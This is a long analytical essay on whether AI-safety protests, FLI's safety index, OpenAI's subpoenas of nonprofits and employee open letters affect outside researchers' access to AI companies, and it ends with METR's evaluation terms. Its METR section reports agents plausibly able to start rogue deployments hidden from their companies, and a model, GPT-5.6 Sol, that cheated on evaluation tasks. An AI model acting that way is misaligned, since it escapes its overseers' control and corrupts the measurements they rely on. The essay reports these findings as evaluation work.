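More than 100 people demonstrated at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Dozens sat or stood in the doorway, and private security guards could not persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. An officer told Pho that all four would be released with a ticket and a court date (*S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026).

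This protest was unusual because researchers openly took part. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who had talked to Transformer about the value of model access, addressed the crowd. So did Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from Anthropic in September. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said the next step was for governments to tell companies they can't develop technology that the companies themselves say endangers everyone.

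None of the three was among the people Focal News described as blocking the door, but Anthropic could easily associate them with the blockade. If it later refused Krueger or Ladish a project, the refusal could be retaliation. Only 16 days had passed by 5 December, too few for the lack of an invitation to be evidence of that.

On 23 November, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the same building. Callender wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists other demands, including that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that the strike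 reached its tenth day on 2 December. According to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), Callender said that several Anthropic employees had stopped to talk and were sympathetic, and Callender planned to move on to OpenAI if Anthropic did not give in.

### Outside access during the protests

The companies kept working with outside evaluators throughout this period. OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-5 after the February 2025 blockade. Outsiders also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the month Reichstadter was fasting outside its offices. Apollo Research announced its placement inside OpenAI in November 2026, a year after the lockdown and seven months after the attack on Altman's home.

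This is fairly good evidence against strong spillover. OpenAI had several excuses to shut evaluators out, but instead it gave some of them more access. Access might have grown faster without the protests, though. Apollo Research is also well known, and no executive would confuse it with Stop AI. A graduate student asking to visit a team for the summer has no such reputation, and nobody else would hear about it if the company turned the student down.

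The news accounts by WIRED, KQED and Goldman do not mention any outside researcher losing access, a joint project or an event invitation, but reporters covering an arrest or a death threat had no particular reason to ask about such losses.

### How tighter security could affect other researchers

After a threat, a company may restrict visitors to protect its staff, and the restrictions then also apply to people who had nothing to do with the threat. Outside researchers can therefore lose access to the offices even if no one at the company is angry with them.

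Guards and locked doors affect people who come into the building, such as embedded evaluators, visiting co-authors and workshop guests, but not researchers who use an API from another city or testers who work remotely on an unreleased model. Supervising visitors already takes staff time, and extra escorts and checks would add to it. A team that was unsure whether to host someone might then decide not to.

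Vetting could restrict outside researchers' access more than locks, because it can also apply to people who work remotely. A security team may check visitors' backgrounds for links to protest groups, but those links are a poor guide to danger. Anyone could join the PauseAI server where Moreno-Gama posted his 34 messages, so a company that rejected everyone who had posted there would mostly reject harmless people, probably including some alignment researchers. Information about membership can also be out of date. In an internal warning, OpenAI described Kirchner as being from Stop AI, although he had posted hours earlier that he was no longer part of it.

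The people doing the vetting, such as guards or background-check contractors, may also know too little about the field to realise that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations. In 2023, people who feared spillover mostly expected it to come from offended executives and engineers. A cautious security department could also restrict researchers' access, even if no one at the company resented the campaigning.

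Even then, it would be hard to attribute any particular refusal to protests, because companies also vet outsiders to protect trade secrets and model weights. The clearest evidence of a link would be a new rule, soon after a threat, to screen visitors for membership of campaign groups. OpenAI's measures after the two violent incidents were narrower, as it protected its staff on the day and told them to watch the doors. It was responding to alleged acts by individuals whom the campaign groups had disowned, and PauseAI's marches gave it no comparable reason to restrict entry.

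## The Future of Life Institute: answered by companies and subpoenaed by one

Unlike most of the protesters, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, has regular dealings with AI companies. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and grades the safety of the companies trying to build it. Most of the large American companies have answered its survey. OpenAI answered it twice in 2025 and subpoenaed FLI for documents the same year.

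FLI started the public debate about a pause with an open letter in March 2023. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also wanted the labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no major lab paused.

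FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, goes further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The statement had more than 120,000 signatures by early December, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts six current employees of Anthropic among the signatories, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none of those companies' leaders. The chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai did sign.

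### How the index gathers evidence

FLI has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, starting with *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). For each edition, FLI staff collect public material such as safety policies, research papers, benchmark results, executives' statements and news reports. They also send each company a survey about things companies seldom disclose, including whistleblowing rules, outside testing and internal use of new models.

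The staff sort this evidence into six domains. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A+ to F in each domain, and FLI averages the grades. Each expert decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence. FLI cannot check most of what companies tell it and acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

FLI's campaigning and its grading overlap. Since December 2025, one of the index's indicators has recorded whether a company endorsed the superintelligence statement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members, including Russell and David Krueger, share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. Both have supported protesters. A company that wanted to avoid slowdown advocates would therefore have good reason to ignore the survey.

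### Which companies answered

| Edition | Answered the survey | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (pointed to public material); OpenAI (declined to support the project) |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
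| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |

The response rate rose from two of six companies to five of nine. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that their participation "shows that they care".

Companies may also have answered for less flattering reasons. FLI cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition, which made it much less work. Companies also get credit for answering. In 2024 FLI lowered a company's grade by one step in one domain if it did not engage. A step is worth about 0.3 points, or roughly 0.05 once averaged over six domains, so the penalty was small. The publicity probably mattered more. When OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed OpenAI's thorough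 survey answers among the things that set it apart.

Whatever the companies' motives, FLI's campaigning did not stop them from answering its surveys. Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered for the first time in autumn 2025. FLI sent that survey on 13 October, with a deadline of 31 October, and published its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence on 22 October, so some answers may have arrived before the statement. The 2026 survey is a better test because FLI sent it in April, six months after the statement and two months after launching a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all answered again, and Meta answered for the first time.

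xAI is the only company that answered and later stopped. FLI does not give a reason. Musk's company had put up with the 2023 letter, which Musk signed, and had answered three surveys, so its poor grades seem at least as likely an explanation as FLI's advocacy.

### What OpenAI disclosed about outside testing

In its first set of answers, given in the summer of 2025 about its o3 model, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs had tested the model before release. They tested early versions as well as the final candidates. The most access any of them received was to a version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. None could retrain the model freely or read its internal activity.

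The longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks and at most three. Testers could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap. They did not need OpenAI's approval to publish tests they ran independently on the released model.

The second set, in the December edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered GPT-5. The terms were mostly the same, but the testers now also included SecureBio, which tests for biological hazards, and two groups that tried to break the model's safeguards. The British institute also saw the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and the reasoning of the models that do the monitoring. OpenAI added that many of its own teams were using the model before outside testing finished. If internal use had been dangerous, the outside testers would have found out too late.

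Outside researchers can use these answers to compare companies and ask one for access that another has given. In the same edition, Google DeepMind reported giving an evaluator more than three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a tester can cite when asking OpenAI for more time. Google DeepMind had only switched off safety filters, so a tester can ask it to provide a version without the safety training, as OpenAI did for its own model.

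But a survey response gives researchers far less than model access does. The company writes the answers, can skip any question, and leaves out anything confidential because FLI publishes the responses. Answering takes some staff time and a lawyer's review, while giving a tester an unreleased model requires the company to prepare special versions, protect them from theft, and accept that the tester may find something embarrassing shortly before a launch.

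Answering the institute's survey and giving outsiders access to models also don't reliably go together. In the summer of 2025, xAI answered the survey and reported that it had commissioned no independent testing before release. Anthropic ignored the same survey, although it had been giving outsiders early access to its models since ARC's work on Claude. OpenAI refused to take part in the 2024 index after letting ARC test GPT-4 the year before.

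The survey record is therefore weak evidence about research access but better evidence about goodwill. A company that was punishing slowdown advocates could have ignored FLI's survey with almost no consequences, and by 2026 the three leading companies had all chosen to answer it.

### The subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk, one of its co-founders, over its conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit business. In American civil cases, each side can use subpoenas to demand documents from people and organisations outside the dispute. OpenAI sent subpoenas to groups that had criticised it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits had received them by 15 October.

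FLI was one of them. An October 2025 article in The Verge, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, also names Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, is the seventh.

The best-documented case is that of Encode, which works on AI regulation and has three full-time employees, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In Calvin's account, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy came to the door one evening as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. Among other things, OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill that required more transparency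 from large AI companies and protected their whistleblowers. Encode had worked on the bill and had also criticised OpenAI's restructuring.

The Midas Project received a nearly identical demand. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told The Decoder that OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. Johnston has said elsewhere that the company also asked about every former employee the group had spoken to, and what the group had told them.

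OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were an ordinary part of the Musk case. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early on, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

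The groups deny that Musk is behind them. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told The Decoder that any such suggestion was "false and a distraction". Calvin believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

### What the subpoenas cost the recipients

An organisation with three employees has to take time from its other work to answer a broad demand for documents. Johnston found it "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address and questions for him. He has also said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project afterwards. A small group that publishes criticism of rich companies may need that insurance more than most organisations do.

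Calvin also did not speak publicly about OpenAI's demand for messages about SB 53 for about two months. He did not want to distract from the bill while it was under debate, and spoke only after the governor had signed it. This was his own choice, and it may have helped the bill, but it meant that the public did not learn of the demand while legislators were still considering the bill.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected to the subpoenas on the day Calvin went public. Posting in a personal capacity, he said he was possibly putting his whole career at risk and then wrote that "this doesn't seem great", Fortune reported. He argued that OpenAI should not act in ways that made it a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. Another senior employee defended the subpoenas in public, which suggests that OpenAI does not have a single attitude to its critics.

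OpenAI seems to have gained little. Calvin says that Encode's lawyers refused in writing to hand over his private communications and that OpenAI never replied. SB 53 became law. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, but criticism of it continued. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation later complained to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the company was tied "not just at the hips but at the ankles" to the nonprofit that formally governs it.

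The Musk case went to trial in spring 2026. No court seems to have ruled publicly on whether the demands to the nonprofits were proper.

### What OpenAI was reacting to

Slowdown advocacy poorly explains which groups OpenAI subpoenaed. The San Francisco Foundation was worried about what would happen to charitable assets, not about superintelligence. OpenAI also knew several of the other groups mainly as opponents of its restructuring. PauseAI, Stop AI and MIRI campaigned much more directly for a halt, but none of them is among the seven recipients that have come forward, although other recipients may have kept quiet.

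The dates are also evidence against it in FLI's case. If the seven groups named in the press are the ones NBC News counted, OpenAI had subpoenaed FLI at least a week before the superintelligence statement came out. The 2023 letter was more than two years old by then.

FLI's connection to Musk is a better explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) mentions that he supported the institute in its early years. He also signed its 2023 letter. A lawyer looking for Musk's influence would have had an obvious reason to ask FLI about its funding. OpenAI's suspicion of Musk also appears to have been sincere. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that just before the trial, Kwon asked two state attorneys general to investigate Musk for anti-competitive behaviour.

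Still, the Musk case does not explain everything OpenAI asked for. To find out whether Musk paid for Encode's work, OpenAI would need financial records and perhaps messages with his staff, but not every private message about a transparency bill. Asking for all of those messages looks more like an attempt to learn about, or discourage, lobbying for regulation. Most likely, the lawsuit gave OpenAI a real reason to contact these groups, and OpenAI then asked for much more than the lawsuit justified.

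Meanwhile, OpenAI kept answering FLI's survey. It submitted its second set of answers in the weeks around Calvin's post. Revanur, whose organisation OpenAI had just subpoenaed, was on the panel that graded them. The December edition recommended that OpenAI lobby less against state safety laws and act "less adversarially" toward people who said its products had harmed them. OpenAI answered the survey again the following spring.

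This mixture may have arisen because different people handled the two matters. Safety staff could benefit from a good grade and lawyers in the Musk case from documents, and neither group had to settle on a company-wide policy toward FLI. If so, an outside researcher can't infer much about the safety team's goodwill from the legal department's conduct, or vice versa.

### Was any research access at stake?

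The seven recipients are advocacy groups, watchdogs and a charitable foundation, and none is among the outside testers that OpenAI named for o3, GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Some of their staff may have used OpenAI's ordinary products for research, but there is no report that the company closed their accounts. The subpoenas therefore can't show whether OpenAI would take access away from a critic who had it.

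The subpoenas provide some evidence about whether a company's dispute with campaigners affects outside evaluators. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, SecureBio and the American and British government institutes had all tested GPT-5.5 before its release. It also gave METR early access. OpenAI's legal dispute with safety-minded nonprofits did not visibly harm the established evaluators.

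The case does expose a gap in the break-even example from the 2023 debate, which counted lost access as the only price of campaigning. On that calculation a group with no access has nothing to lose. If s is the chance that a campaign leads to a legal demand and C is the cost of dealing with one, the condition becomes

m × W > q × V + s × C.

Suppose a group has no access, so V = 0, but faces a 20% chance of a subpoena that would cost it 5 units. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as for a researcher with a 10% chance of losing access worth 10. With W at 25, both break even if the campaign raises their chance of winning further access by four percentage points. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show how legal costs could discourage a group from campaigning even if it never had access to a model.

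Evaluators with access could become more cautious too. OpenAI asked two small nonprofits for their messages about legislation or with lawmakers and journalists. An evaluator who talks to legislators about access rules might reasonably wonder whether a company could demand those messages, and might say less. No evaluator has publicly reported saying less for this reason. Even an organisation that had never criticised anyone could receive a subpoena in an unrelated lawsuit.

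## Jobs and careers: does public advocacy close the door?

Many outside researchers have never tested an unreleased model but hope to work for an AI company. A job there can give them years of access and usually comes with a large salary. Companies reject most applicants without explaining why, so if they penalise slowdown advocates, they could hide it most easily in hiring.

### Why applicants might keep quiet

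In 2024 a participant in an online discussion argued that the AI safety field produces too little criticism of AI companies, because critics bear the downsides themselves while everyone shares the benefit. Many newcomers to the field want to work for an AI company eventually, and the participant thought they were right to believe that a reputation as a critic would "essentially sacrifice" that chance. Strong criticism would then come only from people who had already given up on such jobs.

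The writer gave no example of a rejected applicant, but had found it easier to criticise the companies after spending time in London and Washington among people with fewer ties to those companies. Social pressure may therefore keep people quiet even when they aren't looking for a job.

Another participant ran a website grading AI companies on safety and had received overwhelmingly positive feedback from senior people in the field, though critics of the site may not have written in. The first writer replied that detailed grades threaten a company less than a challenge to its whole strategy. If so, slowdown advocates should expect a worse reception than other critics, because they object to the company's main activity.

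### What employees feel able to say

In 2025 two writers urged safety researchers inside AI companies to say publicly that they would prefer a ban to the current race, if that was their view. They also asked outsiders to be sceptical of anyone who joined a company and stayed silent. One of the two described friends who refused to speak out because they expected to lose their colleagues' respect, or possibly their jobs.

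Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the request. He doubted that a ban was politically achievable, and he expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to reduce his influence at the company. He did not expect companies to fire people for such statements, since that could create a martyr, but he worried that senior managers would start to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers". He thought this had already happened to some extent, partly because safety staff had repeatedly left OpenAI in groups.

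Nanda also accepted limits on what he says in interviews. Communications departments often ask for the right to edit a podcast, and an employee who causes trouble may not get permission to do another. He tries to say only true things and avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that listeners could draw wrong conclusions if they thought he was saying everything he believed.

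Nate Soares of MIRI thought this did too much harm, because people who hear cheerful technical interviews assume that scientists have the situation under control. If a company silenced a researcher for mentioning in passing that the race was insane, he thought the researcher should probably leave and say why. Nanda answered that in large companies, the staff who approve interviews have little to do with the staff who choose safety techniques, so a strict media policy reveals little about the rest of the company. By the same reasoning, a communications department could dislike a campaigner without the hiring team knowing or caring. But a hiring manager may still wonder whether an applicant with a public record of campaigning will follow the media rules.

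Employees' experiences varied. One Anthropic employee favoured a decades-long global moratorium and regularly said so inside the company. They found that this did not harm them much, but did not expect the same to be true elsewhere. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, although in hindsight there was often nothing specific to fear. At one point this researcher hardly cared about staying at OpenAI but was still scared of being fired.

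### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

OpenAI once asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI withdrew the terms after the press covered the case, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts. It kept them only where the company and the employee had each promised not to disparage the other.

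These agreements affected outside research because people who leave AI companies often become outside researchers. Transformer mentions that Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, now runs ARC, and that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. A former employee could therefore have been bound to stay silent about a company while assessing its models or advising a government about it, and nobody reading the advice would have known. One participant in a discussion of the agreements considered this their most worrying feature. Another thought OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had enforced them, so their main effect depended on how constrained each person felt. Some people may not have noticed the clause.

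The agreements covered criticism of every kind, so they did not single out slowdown advocates, and they could not affect anyone who had never worked at OpenAI. Still, they are the clearest documented case of an AI company penalizing people for speaking. OpenAI backed down under bad publicity, which supports Holly Elmore's claim that public pressure works.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop applying such agreements to criticism related to risk and to support a culture of open criticism. The Hill reported that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. Nanda signed under his own name, and AIWI's later record of the case lists him as a current Google DeepMind employee.

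### Evidence of fear

The anonymous signatures are evidence that some employees expected punishment. A former OpenAI employee also feared professional retaliation, even after leaving, and spoke to Transformer only anonymously. This person described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected a refusal avoided some projects.

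A survey from October 2026 gives much higher figures. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

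Those numbers deserve little weight here. A commercial firm, Movchan Agency, ran the survey, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than safety researchers at frontier companies. The question also combined several kinds of concern, so someone who kept quiet about an inflated accuracy figure would count. Most importantly, it was about internal meetings, and the survey can't show whether contradicting a manager in front of colleagues is more or less risky than signing a public letter about the whole industry.

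Employees may also fear penalties too mild to prove. One insider told interviewers that using a company's official reporting channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation for concerns they raise in good faith. That may help against a dismissal, but it is harder to apply when a manager becomes less friendly or an employee misses a promotion. The policy also offers little to applicants, because they don't yet have a job at the company to protect.

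### Evidence of penalties

No applicant appears to have publicly reported losing a job offer from a frontier AI company because of slowdown advocacy. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason and have little to gain from publicising a guess.

A penalty for public advocacy could be hard to detect from hiring results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes offers to 5% of qualified applicants and that public advocacy halves a person's chance to 2.5%. If 20 advocates applied, the chance that none would get an offer is about 60% with the penalty and 36% without it. One such round of applications could not distinguish a company that penalises advocates from one that ignores their views. A single offer would not prove the company neutral either, because the chance of at least one offer is about 40% even with the penalty.

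Individual hires can at least show that companies don't reject everyone who publicly supports restraint. Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic Elmore condemned, is a partial example. He supports strong, coordinated restraint on AI capabilities and said on joining that he expected to be more vocal about misalignment and regulation than the typical Anthropic employee. But he had not organised protests, and he says in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he showed the announcement to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. His case shows that Anthropic will employ a well-known researcher who openly favours restraint, but a less prominent applicant who had picketed its offices might fare differently.

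The evidence is better for people who already work at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute counted 15 current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the signatories of its call to prohibit superintelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in the 2025 exchange that racing to build superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe was really bad, and that he had been loud about this before. He still worked at OpenAI in July 2026, as did Joshua Achiam, who had feared for his career when he criticised the company's subpoenas. Achiam no longer led mission alignment, but no public evidence connects that change to his criticism.

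Some employees who raised concerns lost their jobs. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. Neither case began with a public call for a slowdown. The cases may still frighten potential campaigners, because employees who see a critic leave can't easily tell whether criticism was the reason or, if it was, which kind of criticism was the problem.

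There is therefore much stronger evidence that people fear being penalised for slowdown advocacy than that companies penalise it. The fear can do damage even without penalties. If a student doesn't sign a letter because a company might one day object, the field loses that signature even if the company would not have cared.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published the largest public statement of this kind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" such research. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

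The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatures on the first day, and the total had passed 1,300 by early August. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce:

| Company | Signatories | Estimated employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
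| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Staff at xAI were largely absent.

Anthropic endorsed the letter, noting that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools for doing so. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Google and Meta do not appear to have endorsed the letter as companies, although senior staff at both signed.

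There are no public reports of a company punishing someone for signing. This is unsurprising at Anthropic and OpenAI, where punishing an employee for signing would mean punishing support for the company's own stated position. Signatories at Google took slightly more risk because they had no such endorsement to cite, but Anca Dragan, the company's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, also signed.

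Some of the personal comments published with the letter are more informative, because they go beyond what the companies endorsed. Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought that people might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and that it was prudent to prepare for both. If OpenAI objected to employees discussing a ban in public, these comments were an obvious occasion to respond. It had not visibly done so by early December, but only about four months had passed, and a mild penalty would probably remain private.

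### Does the letter protect outsiders who want a halt?

The letter attracted so many employees partly because its requests were so modest. thezvi, who supports it, argues that its organisers got signatures by talking about "pacing" instead of a pause and by not spelling out the risk of extinction. Soares called the letter progress but still too soft, and wanted its signatories to say that society may need the option to stop. thezvi agreed with his wording but thought far fewer people would have signed if the letter had included the word "stop".

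The Future of Life Institute's statement made a stronger demand and drew far less support from AI company employees. Only 15 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed it, compared with 1,095 at the same companies in the early count for "Pacing the Frontier". Fear could explain part of the difference, but so could disagreement, which Nanda gave as his main reason for not calling for a ban. The campaigns also recruited differently, as employees wrote "Pacing the Frontier" for one another to sign, while the institute sought signatures from the general public.

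The letter also blames nobody in particular. It says competition stops any company from slowing down alone, which gives every employer an excuse. Many outside campaigners reject that excuse and accuse particular companies of endangering everyone. A manager could agree with an applicant that a slowdown is needed and still not want to hire someone who had called the team immoral. This would be a penalty for attacking the company, so an outsider who wanted a halt but criticised the race as a whole might avoid it.

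Employees are also better protected than applicants. A company that fired an employee for signing a letter would attract news coverage and perhaps a lawsuit, but it can ignore an application without risking either. It could therefore tolerate its own dissenters and still avoid hiring new ones.

Even so, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, so an interviewer there would have trouble rejecting a candidate just for supporting slower AI development. That opinion would have been much more unusual among company leaders in 2023, so campaigning then may count against a researcher less now than they expected. Companies could also become less accepting of this view. Public statements stay searchable for years, and a student who signs one today can't know what companies will think of it when they apply.

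## METR: wider access alongside more critical findings

An evaluator that publishes criticism of an AI company takes a bigger risk than an employee who signs a letter the employer endorses, because the company can stop inviting the evaluator. METR is the best-documented example. It has tested companies' models since GPT-4, it publishes the terms on which it works, and in 2026 it published several findings the companies had reason to dislike.

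### Tests of single models, 2023 to 2025

METR began as ARC's evaluation team, whose work on GPT-4 and Claude came up in the 2023 pause debate. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR later asked people not to regard this work as an audit.

The companies then seem to have stopped giving METR early access. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety believed it regularly saw models before release. METR's own list of evaluations fits this. It shows no evaluations in partnership with a company between those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and that of GPT-4o in August 2024.

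That gap of almost 17 months is the closest thing in METR's history to what people who feared spillover had predicted. It began in the spring when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter and PauseAI held its first protest. But there is no evidence that the campaigns caused it. Stein-Perlman thought other evaluators also had little access before release, and METR's priority at the time was to develop the science of evaluation. METR also regained access while the campaigns were still growing, which would be odd if they had caused the gap.

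METR published seven evaluations in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic between August 2024 and April 2025. The last covered OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI gave outside testers of o3 at most three weeks, less than the European code's 20 business days.

Over the next 17 months METR published only four more evaluations of this kind. Its priorities had changed, so the low count is not a reliable sign that companies were withdrawing. METR's *Updates* records that in January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release was not enough. METR began to assess whole companies, including the models they used internally.

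### The Frontier Risk Report

The first such assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected a highly robust rogue deployment to become more plausible within months.

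METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts about itself could appear in the public version. No company could veto the public report as a whole. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

The terms still gave the companies a lot of control. Until it approved the use of its non-public information, any company could leave the project without the public finding out. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have left, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR disclosed these removals only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

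Five weeks after publishing the report, METR returned to stricter terms for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Both sides understood informally that the review was about confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

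OpenAI nevertheless approved an unflattering text. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This measurement is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

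The table compares these terms with those of two later projects.

| Project | What companies shared | Who approved publication | What METR could not see, do or publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Early access to the models | The companies | Fine-tuning of GPT-4; METR had no right to disclose findings |
| o3, April 2025 | Early and final versions, for at most three weeks | OpenAI, if its published contract terms applied | Free retraining; the model's internal activity |
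| Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | Best internal models of four companies, raw chains of thought, non-public information | METR, but companies approved non-public facts | Details that companies removed or made anonymous |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final version, a version without guardrails, raw chains of thought, written answers | OpenAI | Deep access to internal systems |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | METR, but OpenAI could redact | The main model involved; many verbatim quotations; events outside the agreed dates |
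| AI research at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR, but Anthropic could redact | Unrestricted access to systems and unreleased models; most of the best evidence |

METR's access became much deeper between 2023 and 2026, but its freedom to publish varied by project rather than improving steadily. The same company could agree to generous terms in March and require approval before publication in June.

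### The Hugging Face investigation

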